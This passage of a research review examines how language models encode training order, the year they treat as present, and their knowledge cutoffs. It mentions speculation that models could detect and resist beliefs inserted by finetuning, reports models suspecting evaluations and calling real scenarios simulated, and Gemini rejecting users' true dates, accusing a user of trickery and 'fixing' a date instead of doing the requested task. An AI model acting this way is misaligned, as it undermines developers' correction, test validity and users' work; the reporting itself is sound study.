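An axis built only from stages 5 and 6 also put all six averages in the right order, with the four earlier stages beyond stage 5. This is stronger evidence than the first result, because if the averages differed only by chance, the two used to build the axis would lie at opposite ends and the other four somewhere in between.

A shared direction u would explain this. Suppose each average is

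c_k = c₀ + s_k u + e_k

where c₀ is common to all stages, s_k rises with recency and e_k is an accident of the particular aliases. The difference between two averages is then (s_i − s_j)u + (e_i − e_j). It points roughly along u if the two stages are far enough apart on it, whichever stages they are. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found larger gaps between recent stages than between early ones, so the last two should work better than the first two. In this invented example, recency affects only the first number and the second is noise:

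| Stage | Average | On the axis c₆ − c₅ | On the axis c₂ − c₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.4) | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.4) | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| 3 | (1.2, 0.3) | 2.25 | 0.36 |
| 4 | (2.2, −0.2) | 4.50 | 1.26 |
| 5 | (3.6, 0.2) | 7.10 | 1.64 |
| 6 | (5.6, −0.3) | 11.35 | 3.04 |

The early axis swaps stages 2 and 3. In the real data, axes built from stages 1 and 2 or from stages 2 and 3 also misplaced a few neighbouring averages in several runs.

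### Telling early names from late ones

Averages over thousands of people can line up even when individuals are hard to place, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained linear probes to tell the stages apart. They trained each probe on 80% of the aliases from two stages and tested it on the other 20%. The probe that separated stage 1 from stage 6 was right more than 90% of the time, or about 80% with the more natural aliases. Neighbouring stages were harder to separate, especially early ones. The probes worked best in the second half of the layers, at the end of the alias and at the last token of the prompt.

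The probe's accuracy fell to chance (50%) when the finetuning data were mixed from the start, when the model was not finetuned, or when the probe's labels were random. The effect also appeared in three small Qwen2.5 models, in Llama-3.1-8B with a finetuning method that uses less compute (about 85% accuracy), and when the model saw every sentence only once.

The signal is tied more to the person than to any particular sentence. In one test, every person appeared in two stages, but with different questions in each. Probes then correctly identified a question's stage only about 60% of the time.

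A model can also learn to report which training stage an alias came from. After two stages of finetuning, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model to answer "Which training stage is this alias from?" with A or B. It answered correctly for 79.8% of the aliases that were not used in this extra training. The extra training supplied the correct stages as labels, as a probe's training does. The result therefore shows that the model's later layers can use information about the stage, but not that they do so without such training.

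### Recency or strength of memory

To find out whether the axis reflects first or latest exposure, they repeated one earlier group's data as a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the most recent end, which rules out first exposure. But groups that had originally followed the repeated one sometimes moved with it and reversed their order. A timestamp should not change for those groups, because the model had not been trained on them again.

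More training also moved a group towards the recent end. When one stage lasted 15 passes through the data instead of five, its average was farther from the previous stage's. Krasheninnikov and colleagues expect that a large enough difference in training would reverse the order of two stages, though they don't report testing this.

These results suggest that the axis may measure how strongly the model retains a name. Retention would be strong for recently learned names, weaker for older ones, and zero for names that were not in its training data. This fits the positions of the unseen groups, which lay at the far end of the axis, level with or beyond the oldest groups. The gaps are also largest among recent stages, as they would be if retention halved with each later stage.

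The results of mixed training are harder to explain on either account. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups shuffled together, every group became equally recent and received the same amount of extra training. The averages moved closer together but kept their order, and new probes still distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with about 63% accuracy. Most of the decline came in the first few passes. Training apparently puts little pressure on the model to erase a difference that does not affect the objective, so part of the signal may be left over from the original sequence.

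### Controls for confidence, loss and activation size

A probe could succeed by detecting something simpler than training order. In a model finetuned in two stages, activations at the last token were about 4.5% longer for names from the later stage. Activation length cannot fully explain the probes' success, though, because they still reached about 70% accuracy at another position, where the average lengths were identical.

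Krasheninnikov and colleagues controlled for such differences by sorting names into bins according to six statistics of the activation, including its length and largest value. They kept equal numbers of early and late names in each bin, trained a new probe on these names, and compared it with a probe trained on a random selection of the same size. The balanced probe did clearly worse at only two or three of the last ten token positions. Balancing seven measures of the model's output, such as entropy and the highest logit, lowered accuracy at two positions, but by a larger amount. They also generated 20 continuations for each prompt and measured how uncertain and varied these were. Balancing those measures lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most positions.

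Confidence, at least as measured here, therefore explains some of the effect but not most of it. The groups of statistics were balanced separately, so a combination of them could explain more.

The blog post *LLMs linearly represent the accuracy of their next-token predictions* suggests more specifically that a probe for training order could be detecting how well the model just predicted the text. This would require the model to predict the later tokens of an alias better if it learned the alias recently. In the same Llama model, a linear map could estimate from an activation the logit the model had just given to the correct token, with R² above 0.6 in most of the second half of the layers. Krasheninnikov and colleagues balanced the likelihoods of earlier tokens in the prompt, and this had almost no effect at most positions. That result counts against the proposal, though the bins they used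 for this are a coarse control.

There seem to be no published follow-ups from other groups that repeat the activation experiments, and no failed replications either.

### Does pretraining leave the same trace?

If the effect held in pretraining, a model could in principle tell newer and older versions of a fact apart by when it learned them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also speculate that a model could identify beliefs inserted by recent finetuning and resist them, or that developers could make an inserted belief look old.

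They do not show that any of this happens. Their experiments cover only finetuning, on fairly artificial data and with models of at most 8 billion parameters. Their main hint about pretraining is that the lines from separate runs were roughly parallel, which suggests the direction already existed in the pretrained model. But a general direction for familiar names would also make the lines parallel, even if the model kept no record of the order of its pretraining data. They suggest an axis found by finetuning might be extended backwards to recover that order, but leave this for future work.

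Other research shows that pretraining order leaves a faint trace in a model's outputs. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia and OLMo models, whose developers have published the order of the shuffled training data. They correlated each passage's position in training with the probability the model gave it, which in some tests they measured relative to the probability from another model. Later passages tended to have higher probabilities, with rank correlations between 0.001 and 0.1.

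With a million passages, a correlation of 0.01 is about ten standard errors from zero, so even a tiny effect is detectable. But such a small correlation is very little help in placing any single passage. Even at a correlation of 0.1, assuming roughly normal distributions, the later of two passages would have the higher score only about 53% of the time. The trace lasts, though, and Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of OLMo's first pass through its data after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens.

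This seems to contradict *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced those models, which found that order had little effect on what they memorised. Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, suggests that the earlier test was too strict, since it counted only passages the model could reproduce word for word. He also shows what happens to a passage that OLMo-2 7B sees once. Its loss falls from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then rises to between 2.50 and 2.55 over the next 175. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) calls the remaining reduction the loss retention gap:

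Δ(τ) = (loss at first encounter) − (loss after τ more tokens of training)

Here the gap is still around 0.2 after 200 steps. But fading does not track elapsed time consistently. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) tested finished models on their own training data and found that some early batches had minimal influence on the final weights. How well a finished model does on a batch depends on the optimiser's settings as well as on how long ago it saw the batch.

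### Training order and the calendar

Developers usually shuffle the data within each phase of training, so an article from 2015 is as likely to appear late in a phase as one from 2025. With shuffled data, even a perfect record of training order would not show which facts are current. Training order correlates with publication date only if later phases contain newer text.

Repetition can make recency misleading. Suppose the training text names a former president 90 times and the current one 10 times, in random order. There is a 90% chance that the last mention is of the former president, so a model that favoured the most recent mention would usually give the outdated answer. If the recency signal instead reflected the average time of all exposures, it would hardly distinguish the two presidents, because both averages would tend towards the middle of training.

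Pilchen, Fabre and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, trained 6-billion-parameter models on web snapshots in chronological order, so that the order of training matched the order of events. They compared these with models trained on shuffled data, using more than 7,000 questions about dated facts. The chronological models had more up-to-date and more precisely dated knowledge, and their general ability was similar. The shuffled models did best on older facts, perhaps because the data repeats those facts more often.

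Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of invented people whose jobs and other details changed between 2000 and 2024. Models trained on each person's records in chronological order recalled the latest facts well but quickly forgot earlier ones, even when every record began with its year. Models trained on shuffled records could recall facts from all the years.

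The explanation is that a written year helps a model only when it distinguishes between answers. Over a short stretch of training, the benefit is

(lowest loss without the year) − (lowest loss with the year) = MI(value; year | person and attribute)

where MI is mutual information. If every nearby record has a man working at Google, the year adds nothing. If half of them say Google and half PepsiCo, depending on the year, knowing it can reduce the loss by log 2, or 0.69. Zhao and Zhu measured a benefit close to zero under chronological training. The model therefore learns the newest answer without learning to connect answers with years.

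The web models probably avoided this problem because a snapshot of the web also contains plenty of text about earlier years. Zhao and Zhu could get both benefits by shuffling the older records and ordering only the recent ones. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) describes an earlier approach, conditioning models on dates, which gives the model date information that does not depend on training order.

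Chronological training also makes it harder to identify training-order recency in activations, because a probe that separates early from late material could be detecting the style of a period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the length, grammar, topics and meaning of web documents in three large training collections shift steadily over the years. Training one model on the years in order and another on the same years in reverse would separate the two explanations. A direction for training order should put 2015 and 2025 in opposite orders in the two models, while a direction for period style should put them in the same order in both.

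## The year the model takes to be the present

A language model has no clock, so unless the prompt or a tool supplies the date, what it writes about the present year comes from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured the year a model treats as the present in two ways, by the tense it uses after a written year and by the year it states when asked. In models trained to follow instructions, both results fall within about a year of the end of the training data. But the mechanisms behind them differ, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

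### Finding the year where the tense changes

The associative task gives a model a prompt such as "In 2019 there" and compares the probabilities of five next words. "Was" and "were" count as past. "Is", "are" and "will" are grouped as present or future because the two are hard to separate in English, where "is" can also describe a future event, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled". The associative current year is the first year for which the present or future words are more probable than the past words.

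With these invented probabilities, it is 2023:

| Year | was, were | is, are | will | Present and future together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 2021 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| 2022 | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| 2023 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 2024 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

The year at which a model switches from preferring "was" to preferring "will" should fall near the end of its training data. Text from 2021 uses "will" for 2023, and text from 2023 often uses the present tense. Only later text uses "was" for 2023, and training data that ends in December 2023 contains none of it.

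Six other prompts, such as "In the magic show in 2019, there magically", produced a similar shift. Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and compared them with versions in the present tense. The probabilities of both versions rose as the year approached the end of the training data, then dropped sharply. The score covers the whole sentence, including the year, so some of that drop may only reflect how rarely text mentions later years.

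### Thirteen base models

A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. The table compares the tense results for six of the 13 base models with their official data cutoffs. It also includes results from an older method based on perplexity, which finds the month whose versions of certain documents the model predicts best.

| Model | Data cutoff | Perplexity method | Associative year | Associative month |
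|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | Sep 2020 | Mar 2020 | 2019 | Jul 2020 |
| OLMo-7B | Feb/Mar 2023 | Feb/Mar 2020 | 2022 | Jan 2023 |
| Falcon-RW-7B | Jan/Feb 2023 | Jan 2020 | 2021 | May 2022 |
| OLMo2-1B | Dec 2023 | Oct 2018 | 2023 | Jan 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | Dec 2023 | Sep 2018 | 2024 | Jan 2029 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Dec 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | Apr 2023 |

The associative year from the tense method was off by 0.85 years on average across all 13 models, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method. The advantage comes entirely from the newer models. For the five models with a September 2020 cutoff, both methods were off by about half a year. For the other eight, the average error was about 1.1 years for the tense method and 4.1 years for the perplexity method. The perplexity method estimates when a model's knowledge becomes sparse, so its result can differ from the official cutoff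 without being wrong.

Prompts that include a month, such as "In May 2023 there", lowered the average error slightly, to 0.75 years (nine months). OLMo2-7B accounts for over half of that error, because its crossing came in January 2029, 61 months late. Without that model, the average would be under five months.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also used OLMo 2 to show how the training data sets the crossing. The model was pretrained first on a large collection of web text and then on a smaller, curated mix. They sampled the data from each stage and counted how often the exact words "In [year] there" came before each verb, and how often years and verbs appeared in the same sentence. They then calculated the associative year from these counts.

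| Source of the estimate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

The associative year moved forward between the stages, both in the models and in the counts. In the models, it hardly changed within each stage or during later training. The sample is small, with two models and one change of data, but the models' tense probabilities also matched the counts for individual years better than they matched the overall frequency of each tense.

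### One direction from the year to the tense

To find where OLMo2-7B connects a year with a tense, van Adrichem and colleagues used distributed alignment search, a form of patching that learns what to patch. It starts with a base prompt such as "In 1960, there" and a source prompt such as "In 2090, there", and looks for a direction w of length 1 at one token and layer. The intervention changes only the component of the base activation along w:

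h_new = h_base + (w · h_source − w · h_base) w

Training adjusts w until the edited run predicts the tense that fits the source year, here "will" instead of "was". The researchers trained w on 20,480 pairs of years between 1000 and 4000 and tested it on 1,024 other pairs.

From layer 4 to layer 22, one direction at the last token of the year was enough to control the tense. A random direction gave the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, the share in which both years required the same tense anyway. In a model with random weights, the search found no direction that worked. Switching off attention or MLP outputs also had the largest effect in early layers at the year and in late layers at the end of the prompt. Van Adrichem and colleagues compare this to recalling a fact, with the year as the subject and the tense as the fact.

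But the direction isn't specific to years. The researchers took activations from arithmetic prompts such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" and inserted the component at the last number into a prompt about a year. This produced the intended tense in at least 97% of cases from layer 1 to layer 6. Success fell to 72% at layer 16, 35% at layer 22 and zero by layer 30. Inserting the component from words such as "Amsterdam" mostly failed. So the early layers seem to treat any four-digit number as a possible year, with context mattering only in later layers. The last number in all nine arithmetic prompts is below 2002, so this test covers only replacements that should produce the past tense.

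The choice of years also makes the main test easy to pass. Between 1000 and 4000, the only past years that do not begin with 1 are those from 2000 to the cutoff. A direction that recorded only whether a year begins with 1 would give the right tense for more than 99% of the range. Pairs of years between 2000 and 2050 would be a much better test of whether the direction contains the model's crossing point.

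### The year a model states

The declarative current year is the average of the years a model gives in response to ten prompts, rounded to a whole year. Base models receive text to continue, such as "Today, the year is", while models trained to follow instructions receive questions or requests.

The OLMo 2 base models show only a weak preference for any one year as the present. After both stages of pretraining, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and its chosen year had an average probability of only 6%. After supervised finetuning, which trains a model on example requests and answers, it answered 2023 to every prompt, with an average probability of 60%. The most frequent year in the finetuning data was also 2023.

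Finetuning on instructions apparently makes the model's answer consistent, while the dates in the finetuning examples largely determine which year it gives. When van Adrichem and colleagues removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more, the model still settled on one year, but it was 2021, with a probability of 19%. When they kept the examples and added a constant to all numbers from 1000 to 9999, the stated year moved by almost exactly that constant.

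The researchers found no common pathway behind the year the model states. They used four kinds of prompt, such as "What is the current year?" and "Date today:", and switched off attention or MLP outputs five layers at a time. The layers and tokens that mattered differed between the four kinds. The most influential token was often the first one in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time, because models tend to attend heavily to the first token whatever the text. This evidence is weaker if the researchers tested the base model, which had not yet learned a stable answer. Their prompts included worked examples to elicit a year, and they name the model only as OLMo2-7B, which suggests the base version.

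### Attempts to move the present

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change both years in versions of OLMo2-1B. The simplest method was to put a system prompt before the conversation, containing the words "The current year is" and a target year. They tested all 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A model whose finetuning had included such a prompt for 2023 stated the target year in 94.6% of cases, but its associative year matched the target in only 1.7%. Without such a prompt in finetuning, the figures were 50.7% and 1.4%.

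They also tested the models finetuned on shifted years and two methods that edit a model's weights directly. One method rewrites only the fact of what year it is, and the other rewrites many links between years and tenses. Each cell below gives the stated year, then the associative year.

| Target | System prompt | Shifted finetuning | Edit of stated year | Edit of tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
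| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

No method moved both years reliably. Shifted finetuning came closest, but only for targets a few decades ahead. It moved the associative year forward to 2050 but never back before 2020, probably because most dated text describes the past. Adding 35 years to such text creates past-tense sentences about the 2030s and 2040s, which teach the model something new. Subtracting 35 years creates past-tense sentences about years the model already treats as past, which does little to train the model to use "will" for 1995.

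The tense edit came within six years of each of the eight targets the researchers tried. But its training examples covered 80% of the years between the old present and the new one, so the result shows that an edit can rewrite links between years and verbs in bulk, not that the model has a single setting for the present.

The associative year can also miss a real change, because it records only the first crossing. Van Adrichem and colleagues report a second score, the average of

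−log p(correct tense)

over all 351 years, where only the two tense groups count and the correct tense is past for every year before the target. Suppose a model with a prompt for 2223 still favoured the present or future for every year from 2023 to 2222. Each of those 200 years would contribute at least log 2, or 0.69, so the average would be at least 0.39. The model without special preparation scored 0.30. The past tense must therefore have been ahead for dozens of those years, although the first crossing stayed at 2023. The prepared model scored 0.38, which implies such a change for at least a few years.

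Results from other model families also suggest that a prompt can affect tense. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly.

| Model | Stated year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

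Van Adrichem and colleagues' conclusion that prompting fails to shift the associative year across families and sizes is right for Qwen3.5-9B but too strong for several other models. OLMo2-1B's associative year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, and a model confined to those twelve years could match at most 3.4% of the targets. Qwen3.5-27B matched more than half. In Gemma 3 4B, tense matched the target much more often than the stated year did, and in Qwen3.5-2B slightly more often. Size does not explain the pattern, and the researchers give no other explanation.

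### A second date or a habit of grammar

When a model gives 2058 as the current year but its tense changes at 2030, it might have a second, implicit date for the present, or it might only have learned which verbs usually follow which years.

The word counts are evidence for habit, because a table of counts also has an associative year but contains no view about today's date. A test that used events instead of years also supports habit. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo 2 models prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The past tense was more probable for every event, including those after the cutoff. If the models knew when the events would take place, a general sense of the present that governed tense should have affected these prompts too. However, "during" followed by a named event may be so common in accounts of the past that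 it hides any effect of the date.

Qwen3.5-27B's choice of tense must depend at least partly on the date stated in the system prompt. If it came only from a fixed association between "2040" and "will", it would not change with the system prompt.

The facts a model gives do not indicate a single present year either. When asked for the latest holder of 18 recurring titles and offices, such as the Nobel Peace Prize, the OLMo 2 base models gave the answer current at their cutoff for only 4% of prompts and an older one for 81%. Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found in *Set the Clock* that Llama 2 also favoured older facts, mostly from around 2019, although its data ran to 2022. Finetuning it towards 2022 improved its answers for that year by up to 62%, even when the questions did not mention a date. Finetuning towards 2010 also worked, so training can change the period from which a model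 draws its facts.

A prompt seems to be a weak way to make a model treat an earlier date as the present. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions about events before the models' cutoffs, with instructions to ignore their knowledge of those events. It reports a 52% performance gap between these models and ones that really lacked the knowledge. Having the models write out their reasoning did not remove the influence of that knowledge, even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

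Models may not use a default present where a person would. The blog post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* reports that GPT-4.1 answered yes to the question in its title, whereas a person would assume it meant the most recent December. Other models made similar errors, though the post describes few systematic tests.

A habit of grammar is therefore the simpler explanation for the small OLMo 2 models. Researchers could test for more than that by editing tense in a model and then asking it how old someone born in 2000 is. Such edits did not change the year the model stated, but they might change answers that depend on the present year without naming it.

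### Deployed models that dispute the date

In everyday use, some models have rejected the real date when users gave it to them. Most of the accounts below come from users who noticed a problem with Google's Gemini models, so they do not show how common the problem is or whether other companies' models do better.

In April 2025, a user of Google's developer forum told Gemini 2.5 that the date was 3 April 2025. According to the user's post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), the model replied that its "internal system clock" showed 3 April 2024. A language model has no such clock, and in the developer tool AI Studio it has no access to the date unless someone supplies it. Another forum user sent Gemini a screenshot of a phone showing the date. The model called it hypothetical and kept referring to a speculative future after the user had explained what day it was (*Time craziness from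 the past*).

*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* quotes Gemini's comments on a document. The comments correctly give the current date as 3 April 2025 but recommend rewording events from January and March 2025 as future possibilities. OLMo 2 showed a similar mismatch between the year it stated and the tense it used, although Gemini's error was in its advice rather than its choice of verb.

In May 2025, Android Authority (2025) reported that Google Search's AI Overviews feature had also made this mistake, giving a user the right day and month but the wrong year, 2024. Google later fixed the answer.

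Gemini 3, a newer model, made the same kind of error that autumn. It refused to accept that the year was 2025 and accused the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy of trickery, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. Its pretraining data ran only through 2024, and it accepted the date once Karpathy connected it to the internet. In January 2026, a user showed a model a log with a date in 2026, according to the forum post *Can't get AI studio to think today is NOT the future :-)*. The model treated the date as a bug and tried to fix it instead of making the changes the user wanted.

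Models from 2026 still disagree about the current year when they aren't given a date. On *What year is it today*, a comparison page from the software company Opper, GPT-5.5 answered 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 2025 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 2024. These are single answers, but they show that a newer model does not necessarily state a later year.

### Late dates as a sign of a test

When a user gives a date after the model's cutoff, the date may be correct, a typo or part of an invented scenario. Texts with such late dates in the training data are nearly all forecasts, fiction or mistakes, which may be why models treat the user's date as probably one of these. In the exchange from April 2025, Gemini 2.5's written reasoning listed a test of the model's date awareness as a possible explanation but rated a typo as more likely.

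*Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a user's first-hand account, quotes reasoning from February 2026 in which Gemini 3 Pro, with access to search, described real news as "almost certainly simulated" and suspected a test of how it handled future information. The model took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as further support for this suspicion. The date and the news were real and consistent with each other, so the suspicion most likely arose because they were later than the training data. The user adds that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway, so the suspicion took up time but had little visible effect on its answers.

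A conflict between two dates can have a similar effect. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in simulated businesses, set a scenario on 10 August 2026, but OpenAI's system had separately given GPT-5-mini the date 17 September 2025. Andon Labs' *You can't eval GPT5 anymore* includes traces in which the model noted the mismatch, considered asking whether it should simulate the later date, and then described the setting as a simplified simulation. The scenario's date may have raised suspicion because it contradicted the other one, and a date earlier than OpenAI's might have had the same effect.

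Andon Labs could remove the conflict by changing the scenario's date to the real one, but it wants to run the same test on later models and compare the results. It chose a future date because newer models would recognise an old one as false. Instructing a model to accept a different date works for only some models. In a user's test described in *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, GPT-5.2 gave 6 February 2026 as instructed, but GPT-5-mini gave 12 February.

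All of this evidence is anecdotal, and a model's written reasoning may leave out what determined its response. A controlled experiment would give a model the same task with dates before and after its cutoff, keep all other information consistent with each date, and record whether its actions change and how often it mentions being tested.

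## What the model knows of its own knowledge cutoff

When asked for its knowledge cutoff, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b outputs September 2021. OpenAI gives the cutoff as July 2024. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) reports that the model's answers to questions about the news get much worse for events after September 2023. All three dates were already past when OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

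Four dates need separate names: the developer's stated cutoff, the cutoff given in the model's output, the effective cutoff where the model's knowledge becomes sparse, and the present date. The effective cutoff is the hardest to establish because researchers have to infer it from the model's behaviour.

### Perplexity on dated versions of a text

One method uses texts that exist in many dated versions. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. For each version they measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens:

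perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p(token))

Here N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the ones before it. They averaged each month's results, leaving out the most extreme values, and took the month with the lowest average as the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

Pythia and two other models trained on the Pile, a public text collection, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia versions from March 2020. The Wikipedia copy in the Pile dates from that month and is counted three times. The RedPajama model's training data include a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its perplexity was lowest on versions from mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from versions before 2023. Web crawls pick up old copies of articles from other sites, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies with small differences.

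The method finds the version of a text that dominates a model's training, not the last event the model could know about. The dominant version matters to someone asking about tax rules that change every year. But RedPajama was also trained on the 2023 copy and may have learned facts from it. In van Adrichem and colleagues' comparison with tense, the method placed OLMo 2's cutoff about five years before the end of the model's data, which the same bias towards older versions may explain.

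### Changepoints in accuracy

*LLMLagBench* needs only a model's answers, so it also works for models whose probabilities are not public. It has 1,713 questions, roughly seven a week, about news from 2021 to 2025, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. DeepSeek-V3 graded each answer from 0 to 2, and its grades closely matched those of two human raters.

An algorithm called PELT then looks for dates at which the average score shifts. In its usual form, it divides the scores into segments and chooses the m changepoints between them that minimise

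Σ(score − average of its segment)² + βm

where β is the price of adding a changepoint. Suppose eight questions in date order score 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The squared differences from the overall average add up to 6. With a changepoint after the fourth score, they add up to only 1.5. If β is 1, this changepoint is worth its price, but another would save at most 0.75 and is not.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Changepoints |
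|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 |
| GPT-4o mini | Oct 2023 | Oct 2021 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Apr 2024 | Sep 2022 | Sep 2023, Mar 2024 |
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2023 | Dec 2023 | Feb 2023, Sep 2023 |

Developers give a cutoff for 23 models on the full list. The cutoff in the model's output was earlier than the developer's for 17 of them, in the same month for six and later for none.

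A changepoint can come from refusals as well as missing knowledge. The prompt told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know the answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024. A model trained to decline questions about events after a certain date would show a changepoint there even if it could answer some of them. Refusals can also start too early. *TiEBe* (2025), another test on dated events, found that Sabiá-3 declined unusually often even when asked about events before its reported cutoff.

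Many models have two changepoints. Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such models were first trained on data up to the first date, then on a limited amount of newer text. They did not check this against training records, and their own results give a reason to doubt it. At least 11 models from nine developers have their first changepoint on 19 or 26 February 2023, and nine companies are unlikely to have all ended a phase of training at the same point.

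The models may instead share a source of text, such as RefinedWeb, a public web collection that Cheng and colleagues examined, which ends in February 2023. The questions may also get harder around that date, but this alone should have affected GPT-4o and Grok-4 too, and neither has a changepoint there. Finally, PELT fits only flat segments, so it can turn a gradual decline into two steps.

### Why a model may name too early a date

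People keep writing about a month for years after it ends. The last months before a cutoff may therefore be thin in the training data, and a model could take them for months it knows nothing about. Suppose that each month produces 100 documents about itself straight away and 20 more in each of the next 24 months. If the training data end in December 2024, they contain:

| Month | Documents in the training data |
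|---|---|
| December 2022 | 580 |
| December 2023 | 340 |
| February 2024 | 300 |
| March 2024 | 280 |
| September 2024 | 160 |
| December 2024 | 100 |

A model that counted a month as covered only if it had at least half of the full 580 documents would place its cutoff in February 2024, ten months too early. A better estimate would allow for documents about recent months that had not yet been written by the cutoff.

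No published study seems to have tested this explanation. The nearest support comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that web crawls contain a lot of old text, but their finding concerns when pages were written, not how much people later write about a given month. Grok-4 accurately answered questions about major news up to late 2024, which suggests that thin coverage is not always a problem.

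Thin data also cannot easily explain the largest errors. gpt-oss-120b gives a cutoff two years before its accuracy drops. gpt-oss-20b and OpenChat 3.5 both give September 2021, the real cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model. They may be repeating ChatGPT's output or text about it. The Llama models make the opposite error. They give exactly the date Meta gives (December 2023 for Llama 3.1 and 3.3, August 2024 for Llama 4 Scout), although their accuracy drops months earlier. Their finetuning examples may have contained that date. A stated cutoff may thus be a learned sentence rather than an estimate. Which texts came last in training would be little help in estimating a cutoff, because developers usually shuffle the data.

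### Knowing a fact and claiming to know it

A model that names the wrong cutoff might still distinguish the individual facts it knows from those it doesn't. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, consisting of monthly economic figures, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

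One prompt asks for the value and offers four options, or three for rate decisions. Another offers each value twice, once as something the model claims to know and once as a guess. Since many figures barely change from month to month, the researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would give about 27% accuracy.

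| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it denies knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

Every model was more accurate on facts it claimed to know, so the claims carry some information. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also right about many facts they did not claim to know, while the small Qwen models claimed to know far more facts than they got right.

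The gap for GPT-5 is somewhat smaller than the table suggests, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts and the accuracy only 1,340. The study's other figures imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the 1,340. Its 61% accuracy on denied facts also mixes two periods. For facts from before its knowledge ran out, accuracy was 75%, compared with 33% for later ones. If 33% is what GPT-5 achieves without knowing the answer, it knew a share k of the earlier denied facts, where

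k + 0.33(1 − k) = 0.75

This gives k = 0.63, so GPT-5 could identify the right answer to almost two thirds of them without guessing.

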